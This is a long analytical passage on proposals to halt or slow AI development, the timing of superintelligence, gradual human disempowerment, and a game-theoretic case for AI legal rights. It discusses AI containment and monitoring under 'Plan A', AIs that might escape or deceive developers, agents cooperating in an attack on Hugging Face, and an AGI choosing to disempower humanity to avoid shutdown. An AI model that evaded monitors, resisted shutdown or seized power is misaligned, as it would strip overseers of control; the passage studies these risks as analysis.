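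They also expected a pause to make the eventual transition more abrupt. Between 2006 and 2021, chip performance for the same price doubled every 2.5 years, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in ten years. If a pause covered only software, developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended. This is a good objection to many of the pauses people proposed in 2023, but a weaker one to MIRI's treaty, which also restricts better chips.

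Defenders of a pause reply that very few people have worked on the theory of alignment, so its poor record is weak evidence of what a large, well-funded effort could do. And if researchers found that they did need stronger models, governments could lift the halt and let capability rise slowly.

Research since 2023 supports part of each side's case. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found their fixes by working on small open models, so researchers can learn a good deal without studying a frontier model. But the automated researchers were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so a halt in 2023 would have made the experiment impossible. It would also have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so no one could have studied how hundreds of agents came to cooperate in a break-in.

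The critics were probably right that 2023 was early for a halt meant to help research, but their argument is much weaker against a halt now. Current models do serious work and misbehave in serious ways that nobody can reliably prevent, so researchers would take years to run out of things to study. They might still run out eventually if the most important problems appear only in stronger systems.

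### Research with AI held at a fixed level

Under Plan A, companies would stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when their AIs were about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that people would then work with these AIs for about ten years on alignment and most other problems.

The plan's safety depends on keeping the AIs in data centers they couldn't leave, so they wouldn't have to be trustworthy at first. The connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything these AIs did and alert people to anything suspicious. Researchers would also create some misaligned AIs on purpose, under tight confinement, to see what they tried. Alexander says none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

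People would first have to get enough useful work out of these AIs, which they couldn't be sure of, to build ones that do honest alignment research. They could then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. At best, they might replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI whose good behavior they could prove. Around 2040, they would give fully aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments kept running everyday policy. If those AIs then said that building a safe superintelligence would take until 2100, Alexander would give them that long.

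According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this would work as written. Soares expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who have planned for years to do so are unlikely to listen. But he can imagine the research producing evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, a complete shutdown, which he thinks has a chance.

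Deciding what the AIs should value is another weak point. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the AIs in the scenario become good at philosophy with no explanation of how. The team conceded in reply that this may be very difficult and that they should have thought about it more carefully. Developers can't test whether an AI has reasoned well about ethics the way they can test whether a program runs.

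Choosing the capability level is also hard, because more capable AIs would get more research done but would be harder to confine. Some supporters of a halt think that by the time any treaty is signed, companies will already have reached the limit of what is safe. They would rather spend years finding better uses for existing models. This would be slower, but it wouldn't depend on confining millions of genius-level AIs.

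### Making people more intelligent

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using a halt to produce better researchers. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who might learn to notice when they were fooling themselves. These people would still make many mistakes, but they might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such judgment would be especially valuable for a problem that allows only one critical try.

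*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* aims for many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion is that intelligent, so a population of eight billion has only about a 1% chance of including even one. Nobody has measured intelligence at that level, and it isn't clear what such a person would be like.

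In 2026 people argued over whether human intelligence enhancement could arrive in time. A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* pointed out that an enhanced child born today wouldn't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, while AGI might arrive within 15. Enhancing adults would be faster. But one of the people behind a well-known proposal to edit the genes of adult brains, who writes as kman, now calls the proposal "very overly optimistic" and says it needs big breakthroughs first. He thinks germline engineering, which changes the genes a child is born with, will quite likely work within a couple of decades. If it takes two decades and the children then need 20 to 25 years to grow up, the first would start work about 40 to 45 years from now.

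Kokotajlo is more doubtful about enhancing most of the population. He thinks raising the average by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely fast, and probably more than 60, because most people find the idea strange or abhorrent. A small group of exceptional researchers could exist much sooner, and may be enough to solve alignment.

The post that started the argument replies that even if enhancement is 40 to 50 years away, getting it ten years sooner would still reduce the risk. *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* also addresses the objection, and ranks strong enhancement among the best ways to reduce the danger from AGI. But the case for enhancement is much stronger if a halt comes first. The objection assumes that nobody stops AGI. If a halt is in force, it has to last 45 years for enhancement to arrive. Using the invented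 yearly risks of collapse above, the halt would have a 64% chance of lasting that long at 1% and a 25% chance at 3%.

More intelligent people might not be more careful. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that if everyone were three standard deviations less intelligent, nobody would have noticed the danger. Kokotajlo replied that many of the people racing toward superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent. Both could be right, because people who understand AI better can see more of its dangers but can also build more dangerous systems. Enhancing researchers' intelligence therefore looks safest if the halt stays in force until they have had time to do their work.

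### A permanent ban

A permanent ban needs no scientific breakthrough, but every later generation of governments would have to keep enforcing it. If a ban had a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would probably fail within a century. For it to last, that chance would have to keep falling, perhaps because building superintelligence became as unthinkable as slavery now is in most countries.

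A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed making a very long halt harder to break by dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them, and dispersing the teams who know how to build them. If the deal then collapsed, it might take 10 to 20 years before anyone could train advanced AI again, and governments could use that time to restore the deal. The same reader hoped that over a hundred years the great powers might become as friendly as France and Germany have become in the century since 1926.

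The project replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised a concern about secret projects. A government with 100,000 hidden chips could gain a much larger advantage in a world without advanced computers. The reader answered that most chips break after about five years of use, and that spies would probably discover a secret project anyway.

A permanent ban would also leave people without superintelligent help against other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander thinks that as a delay goes on, the risk from AI falls and the risk from everything else grows, until further waiting does more harm than good. He guesses that that point will come in decades, not centuries.

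People could end up with a permanent ban without ever choosing one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. Leaders might postpone superintelligence on the planned launch day, then postpone it again each time the new date came. Those in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group of leaders may have its own reasons to wait.

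### Slowing down instead of stopping

Some people would rather slow AI down than stop it. Under one proposal from 2026, as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years. Students and workers would have more time to prepare, researchers would keep getting somewhat stronger models, and nobody would have to pick the right moment to stop or restart.

But somebody would have to pick the right speed, which may be just as hard. A ban on training new models is also easier to write into law and to check than a limit on the pace of development. If development continues at a slow, steady pace, capability keeps rising even in years when safety research makes no progress.

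Developers could also advance in small steps, stopping after each one until researchers broadly agreed that they understood the current models. This would keep some of the feedback that the critics of 2023 wanted, while making progress depend on safety. The hard part is deciding when researchers understand enough, especially if a company or a country is losing money while it waits.

### Halting early or late

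Bostrom argues that a pause is most valuable just after AGI becomes possible and before developers deploy it widely. Until then, safety researchers have to guess what the real system will be like. Once they have it, he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, because they can test the system and use it to help. Progress might stay fast for about another year, return to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and then become very slow. An early pause might also seem pointless afterward and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. His advice, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to move quickly to the edge of AGI and then slow down.

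Bostrom's advice to pause late and briefly depends on the last stretch before AGI being safe. Yudkowsky thinks it may not be, because a system capable enough to be worth studying might already be able to escape or deceive its developers. Companies and governments would also have to stop when the rewards for continuing look greatest. If rivals are only a few months behind, those in the lead may not manage even a brief pause.

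Some advocates of a late pause thought the evidence at the time mostly ruled out a need to stop early. They believed models were improving at programming and mathematics faster than they were becoming worse behaved or better at secret sabotage, so useful automated researchers would arrive before dangerous ones. That order is less clear after 2026, which brought both useful automated researchers and the attack on Hugging Face.

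A related argument is that managing a pause well, which requires the people in charge to know which problems to work on, matters more than whether it lasts one year or three. Once AI does much of the research, even a short pause allows an enormous amount of work. One year with half of a company's research effort going into useful safety work provides as much of that work as ten years at 5%.

This argument holds only if AIs can do safety research that people can trust. If nobody can check that research, people will have to do the thinking themselves, and the length of the pause will matter again. Some research also can't be compressed into a short pause, because each result determines the next question. And good managers can do little if a rival ends the pause after a month. The argument is better as advice on how to use a pause than as a reason to accept a short one.

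Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort. These estimates are one researcher's judgment, and they reflect political will as well as the time available for safety work, so they don't isolate the value of time. A world willing to cooperate would probably also have better security, more safety researchers and more cautious leaders, which would account for some of the 68-point difference.

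### What waiting costs people now alive

Most arguments for a halt leave out the people who might die because of the delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure disease and aging. Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people alive today, assuming they want to live longer. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with a fatal illness.

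He assumes that people now have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence went well, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, they should accept a risk of no more than 33%.

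People can also wait while safety improves. Let p be the risk if they launch today, and suppose safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. Write r = −ln(1 − g), let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), and let m₁ be the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if that is negative. The formula gives these waits:

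| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Stop waiting when risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 31 years | 69% |
| 5% | none | 9 years | 21 years | 32% |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance that a launch now would succeed multiplied by about 2.5%, the yearly chance of dying of something else. The chance of success matters because people who die waiting lose only a chance of a much longer life. At a risk of 95%, a launch would succeed one time in 20, so a reduction of well under one percentage point is enough. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little unless the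 starting risk is enormous. The longest waits are therefore worthwhile when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

The last column shows the chance that everyone dies if people launch on the date this method gives. If safety work removes 5% of the risk each year, that chance is still nearly one in three. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, or value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Both changes usually lengthen the wait, though seldom by much. Giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor shortens it, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

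The most serious objection to the model in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is that it leaves out the future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom said in the paper's online discussion that he wouldn't argue that leaving them out is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse after considering everything. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for rushing toward superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

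How long it is best to wait depends greatly on whether future people count. Suppose the aim is only that humanity survives, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year (an invented figure). If the risk from AI starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait before launch is about 64 years, compared with 9 in Bostrom's model. By then the risk from AI would have fallen to about 2%.

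The answer also depends on medicine. Bostrom grants that if people could expect deaths from aging to fall sharply soon, even without superintelligence, it might be best to wait 50 years. Critics complain that he doesn't estimate how likely this is. The likelihood matters for Plan A, which would use human-level AIs to cure diseases during the delay. If that worked, far fewer people would die during the wait than under a treaty that kept AI at its 2026 level.

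Bostrom says that his model doesn't support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a badly run pause could push AI work into secret military projects or less careful countries. Defenders of a halt answer that most of the dangers he lists come from pauses that fail, and are therefore reasons to design a better one. But governments have to choose among halts they could carry out, so they still have to weigh the chance that a halt goes badly.

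### If decades aren't enough

A halt could be worthwhile even if alignment might not be solved for several decades, though people sometimes argue otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of having a reliable solution is 5% today, 30% after 30 years and 70% after 100. A 30-year halt would probably not be long enough, but it would make success six times as likely. Ending the halt at that point would be a mistake if people could extend it.

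The remark is a good objection to a halt with a fixed end date, after which companies resume development regardless of what researchers have found. It would refute every halt only if the extra years helped almost not at all, if any halt was bound to collapse before they could help, or if waiting did too much harm. Even if research never made any progress, people who thought superintelligence would almost certainly kill them would have reason never to build it.

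If only people now alive count, slow progress on safety can favor either launching advanced AI immediately or waiting decades, depending on the starting risk. In Bostrom's model, if safety work removes 1% of the risk each year, it is best to launch at once when the starting risk is 50% but to wait 31 years when it is 95%. MIRI's belief that alignment could take generations is consistent with its call for a very long halt because it also thinks the present risk is extremely high. Someone with a moderate estimate of the risk would have to give weight to future generations to reach the same conclusion.

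Governments wouldn't need to settle any of this before they began a halt. They could make its end depend on evidence, such as safety methods that had kept working, without new fixes, through several small increases in capability. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, he also finds that it is better to launch or wait according to the results than to fix a date in advance. This only works if the people in charge are willing to keep waiting when the results are bad.

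## Whether people keep their place beside more capable AI

Suppose a halt works as its supporters hope. Researchers solve alignment, development resumes, and every AI system does what its owner wants. People could still end up with little influence over their own future, because it might suit each company and government to hand more and more of its decisions to AI.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such an outcome in "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), where "multipolar" means that many organizations and AI systems hold power. In his story, companies adopt AI software that advises managers, then find that it can do most of the managing itself. Companies that automate more make deals faster and take business from those that automate less. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until together they can mine, build and manufacture everything they need.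 Critch calls this a production web. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that such companies would have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". The companies could eventually use up or pollute things that people need and machines don't.

No AI in this scenario has to plot against anyone, and replacing a reckless executive wouldn't help much, since the next one would face the same competitors. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it leads to much the same result whoever takes part. A. Nobody makes a similar claim about the companies that build AI, but in this scenario the pressure falls on every company that uses it.

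Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labor has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. No modern economy has ever been able to do without people, so it is easy to overlook how much this dependence protects them.

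AI could end the dependence on human workers because it may be able to do nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people. A company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power, but training a human expert takes years. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people and nothing comparable for AI. Once students and employers expect AI to take over a field, they have less reason to invest in human skills, and the field becomes even more dependent on AI.

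### A state that stops needing its citizens

A hypothetical democracy has an economy worth 100 a year. Workers earn 60, owners of capital earn 40, and the government taxes all income at 30%. AI then triples the economy and halves what workers earn. The government uses half its revenue to support workers.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 300 |
| Workers' earnings | 60 | 30 |
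| Government revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Part of that revenue paid by workers | 18 (60%) | 9 (10%) |
| Government payments to workers | 0 | 45 |
| Workers' income after tax and payments | 42 | 66 |

The workers are 57% richer and may welcome the change. But a general strike would now cost the government about 10% of its revenue, down from at least 60%. The workers also get two-thirds of their income from the government, which could double the money it has for other things by cutting them off. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can backfire in this way, because it makes people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them.

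A government that relies on AI more than on its citizens' work has been compared to states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens. The comparison is helpful but imperfect. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it still needed Norwegians to run the country, while a government that relies on AI would need its citizens less each year. The danger grows if that government also replaces many of its police and soldiers with AI. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup. AI police and soldiers that obey perfectly would remove both limits, so in this case good alignment makes the danger worse.

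Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. Politicians could overrule its advice, but they would rarely know when they should. Something similar could happen in war, even with the informal understanding between the United States and China on military decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told the broadcaster VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

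Culture might not protect people either. A harmful ideology has usually needed living followers to spread it, which limits the damage it can do before it dies out. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even as it ruined its followers. Companies that profit from automation could also use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians.

In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but can't change where society is going. That would meet the lowest standard of winning but not the standard of human control. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to buy necessities.

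Owning shares in the automated companies might not protect citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's point that English landowners started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders also need a government to enforce their claims, and that government would have less and less to fear from them.

### Whether good advisers would prevent it

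In Critch's story, shareholders eventually can't collect any profits from companies they supposedly own. A critic argued in 2021 that the AIs running those companies must be serving the shareholders badly, because an AI that served its owner well should warn the owner about this. The critic thought that making each AI serve its own user well would basically solve the problem. Critch replied that companies would adopt AI once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage over their competitors, without waiting for it to be reliable enough to keep humanity safe.

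A loyal adviser might even make matters worse. If a company will go bankrupt unless it automates, an honest adviser will tell it to. Competitors need an agreement to escape this pressure, and AI could help by drafting fair terms, forecasting what would happen without a deal, and inspecting each side's compliance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf and can keep up with faster competitors.

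The trouble is that each party can also ask its adviser how to get around the agreement. Suppose a law requires human approval for certain business decisions. A company gains G by breaking it, pays a fine of F if inspectors find out, and has a probability q of getting caught. If it cares only about money, it obeys when

qF ≥ G.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by skipping the human approval that the law requires, and the fine is $50 million. A 20% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. If AI inspectors double that chance to 40%, but better AI raises the gain to $30 million, the company would obey only if the chance were at least 60%, so it breaks the law even though enforcement has improved. The government could restore deterrence by raising the fine to $75 million, but the company would then have more reason to lobby against the law.

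The numbers are invented, but Kulveit and colleagues make the same general point, that the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value of what it forbids. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they think people can still intervene.

### What would show who is right

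The fate of rules that require human control would be better evidence than a fall in labor's share of income, because both sides can expect AI to replace many workers. If the optimists are right, these rules should survive as AI becomes more valuable, inspectors should find evasions faster than companies invent new ones, and companies that keep people in charge should be able to stay in business. If the pessimists are right, human approval will become a formality. Auditors could test for this by planting mistakes in AI recommendations and counting how many the responsible people catch.

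Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how much popular culture it produces. They don't report values for these measures, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. The success of Chen and colleagues' cheap automated researchers gives employers a reason to replace people on well-defined problems. But the models METR tested did badly at designing evaluations, so people still have a place in work that needs judgment.

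Anthropic's six-week delay is mildly encouraging because it suggests that competition leaves a leading company some room to be careful. But part of the pressure for caution at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from employees who are hard to replace. If AI could do their jobs, the companies could ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of influence everywhere.

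### A game between humanity and an AGI

If alignment doesn't guarantee people a place in the future, perhaps they could survive beside unaligned AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for laws that would make peace worthwhile for both people and AI. They consider an AGI whose goals conflict with people's and which could do enormous harm but might lose a war. Each side can ignore the other or attack it. People could attack by shutting the AGI down or retraining it, for example, while the AGI would attack by permanently disempowering humanity.

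| Humanity's choice | AGI attacks | AGI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 for each | 5,000 for humanity, 0 for the AGI |
| Ignore | 0 for humanity, 5,000 for the AGI | 3,000 for each |

If the AGI leaves people alone, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AGI attacks, they get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. So whatever the AGI does, people do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AGI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like some models of an arms race between states.

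Salib and Goldstein argue that the law makes this worse. A company owns its AGI and loses money whenever the AGI pursues its own goals, so the company wants to replace it with a more obedient one. Courts and police will back the company. The AGI therefore expects people to shut it down whatever it does, so threatening to punish it adds no deterrent.

Giving the AGI a legal right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem either. People could withdraw that right later, and they couldn't use any resources it protected for the AGI. A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would also fail, because the winner of a war wouldn't leave the loser a court to sue in.

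### How trade is supposed to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AGIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AGI might invent a vaccine in exchange for some computing power to use as it liked. If either side failed to deliver, a court could make it pay. Each deal would be small enough to enforce, and both sides could keep making new ones.

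In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing future gains less than present ones would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. That is true only up to a point. If p is the chance that any given trade turns out to be the last, the expected total is

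3/p,

which exceeds 5,000 only when p is below 0.06%. If the relationship is less secure than that, no number of possible trades makes it worth more than an attack. The exact threshold depends on their illustrative numbers, but the future of trade has to look very secure whenever each deal is tiny compared with what a conqueror could seize.

Even when peace is worth more, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If the AGI is going to attack, people still get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading peacefully. The rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Treat it as a single decision, and let V be the total value of peaceful trade to each side. Trading is then the better choice if the chance that the other side will also trade is at least

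1,000 / (V − 4,000).

Each side must think the other is at least 50% likely to keep the peace if V is 6,000, but only 10% likely if V is 14,000. Very profitable trade would therefore make peace much easier, but people and AGIs would need some trust before the profits built up.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human history. Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence makes the proposal more believable for an AGI that is about as powerful as people and needs their help. It is less relevant to a much stronger AI, because neither side in these examples could have made the other economically useless.

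### When an AI no longer needs to trade

The proposal covers only moderately powerful AI. Salib and Goldstein think trade could continue long after AI surpasses people at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do research worth 1,000 or maintenance worth 10, and a person can do maintenance worth 5. The AI would need half an hour to do the person's hour of maintenance, and in that time it could do research worth 500. It can therefore gain by hiring the person, even though it is better at maintenance.

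The argument from comparative advantage works as long as the AI's time is scarce. If the AI can run another copy of itself for $1 an hour, and that copy does twice as much maintenance as a person, an hour of the person's work is worth at most $0.50 to the AI. That might not pay for the person's food, and growing the food takes land and energy that could run more copies. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people if it has to live beside them, but it doesn't show that the AI gains more by letting people keep their resources than by taking those resources.

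*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a situation in which people choose whether to trust an AGI or shut it down first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. In this model, conflict is the only equilibrium if the AGI would gain at least as much from fighting as from peace. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) favors cooperation with AGI, but also warns that people can't enforce an equilibrium once AGI surpasses them.

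How much the AI needs people therefore matters most. In one extension of Salib and Goldstein's game, an AGI depends heavily on human workers to run and expand its data centers. Peace is then worth 4,000 to it and a successful surprise attack only 3,000, so peace can be an equilibrium even without new rights. If the AGI depends less on people, peace is worth 3,500 and the attack 4,000, so it attacks. Robots that could maintain the data centers would move the world toward this more dangerous case.

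Expecting this could also undermine cooperation earlier. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, the AGI would have reason to attack then, so people would have reason to attack just before, and by the same reasoning conflict could break out at the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful result requires a game with no fixed end. People might be able to keep the peace temporarily, without knowing when it would stop being worthwhile for the AI, and use the time to solve alignment.

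A powerful AI might also respect property because it wants the law to protect it from other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes giving AIs legal personhood and ownership of their own weights and computing power, argues that AIs would want this protection. That seems plausible, but AIs could agree to respect one another's property and exclude people from the agreement. Human societies have often protected the property of some groups while taking it from others.

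AI property rights would also conflict with measures meant to prevent gradual disempowerment, such as limits on what AIs may own. An AGI that kept earning computing power could eventually own most of the economy without breaking a contract. Salib and Goldstein think the benefits outweigh this danger. They add that an AGI with property has something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud, violence or gaining too much power. But these punishments work only while people can impose them. The proposal might make war less likely at first but make it easier for people to lose control peacefully.

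### Halting to deal with everything else

Gradual disempowerment is one of several problems that could remain after alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also discusses takeover by the people who control superintelligence, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and who gets the resources in space. Some supporters of a halt list others, including permanent mass unemployment, harm to animals and serious moral mistakes. They argue that a halt is the best answer because it gives people more time to work on all these problems at once. Solving one may achieve little if another ruins the future.

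If people had to solve eight such problems, with an independent 90% chance of solving each, their chance of solving all eight would be 43%. If extra time raised each chance to 97%, the chance of solving all eight would rise to 78%. These figures are invented and probably make the case look too strong, because one good institution might help with several problems, and some failures would be terrible without ruining everything.

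One objection to a halt is that an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems itself. Supporters of a halt reply that both ways of building one are risky. If its developers fix its values permanently, they have to get difficult moral questions right beforehand. If they let people correct it, the first people to control it could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would prevent that, but terrorists would have access too. Supporters accept that some design might avoid both dangers, but they think nobody is close to one.

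They also admit that a worldwide halt would be very hard to achieve and might not be the most cost-effective thing to work on. They claim it would still be easier than solving all these problems quickly, which is reasonable if the problems are separate and urgent. But a halt on more capable AI wouldn't by itself stop gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A halt would interrupt that progress, but companies could keep replacing people with the AI they already had. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would both allow this, and the AI available under Plan A could presumably do most people's jobs. Either plan would need separate rules about which decisions people must keep.

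### Alexandr Wang's warning about a handover

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI that improved itself without limits or was a thousand times more capable than them in every field. He thought a future that gives everyone more power over their own life was possible, but that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to reach it.

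Wang was responding partly to a mathematician's use of Anthropic's Claude. Two days earlier, the mathematician had claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the model's help. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the hypothesis, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate it. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas AI research also involves slow experiments and judgments about what is worth trying. Wang listed experimentation and specialized know-how among the remaining gaps.

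Alexandr Wang's essay matters mainly because he runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory. He called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. Free Press Journal notes that Wang doesn't say in the essay whether Meta is on the default path. The next day he added that the path "is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He defended Meta's record by pointing out that it had delayed its Muse model for months and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted every company to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI.

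Zuckerberg's proposal would slow the rise of systems that nobody can control. But most of those customers are people and businesses looking for cheaper ways to get work done, so the proposal could also speed up the replacement of workers and managers that Critch and Kulveit describe. To prevent a handover, companies and governments would also have to decide which jobs and decisions to keep in human hands, and Wang's essay leaves that open.

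## How likely survival is judged to be, and how to act on low odds

People often combine all of these dangers, from a sudden takeover to a slow loss of influence, into a single probability that AI ends in disaster. Published estimates range from about 2% to over 90%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

MIRI's research leaders estimated humanity's odds of survival in *The Problem* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, gave his estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published his the same month, and CBS News reported it in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Will AI kill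 us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects others, including those of Marcus Williams of OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group of AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarizes the latest results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert panel's answers to a related question.

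| Who, and when | Event | Time span | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders, 2025 | Extinction | None given | No aggressive policy response soon | Over 90% |
| Williams, September 2026 (reportedly) | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None given | None stated | About 50% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | 10% |
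| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI "could kill all humans" | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| The same panel | The same | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |

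### Why averaging these figures would be a mistake

The events in the table are quite different. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Someone who expects people to end up powerless but alive would give a high answer to that question and a low one to a question about extinction. The expert panel's question excludes a loss of control in which nobody dies, but it includes a catastrophe that almost nine in ten people survive. Hubinger's wording is ambiguous, since "could kill" may mean that AI will do it or only that it will be able to. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control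 in the very near term. That is another different event, and it has no number attached.

Time spans matter just as much. Hinton once gave a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 5% in ten years, so his new figure of 10% in ten years is about twice as high. (In April 2024 he also put the "existential threat" above 50%, without giving a time span.) On the same assumption, Williams's 70% in three years would become 98% in ten. But nobody in this debate expects the risk to be the same every year. It would presumably jump when someone built a superintelligence, so there is no reliable way to convert one time span into another.

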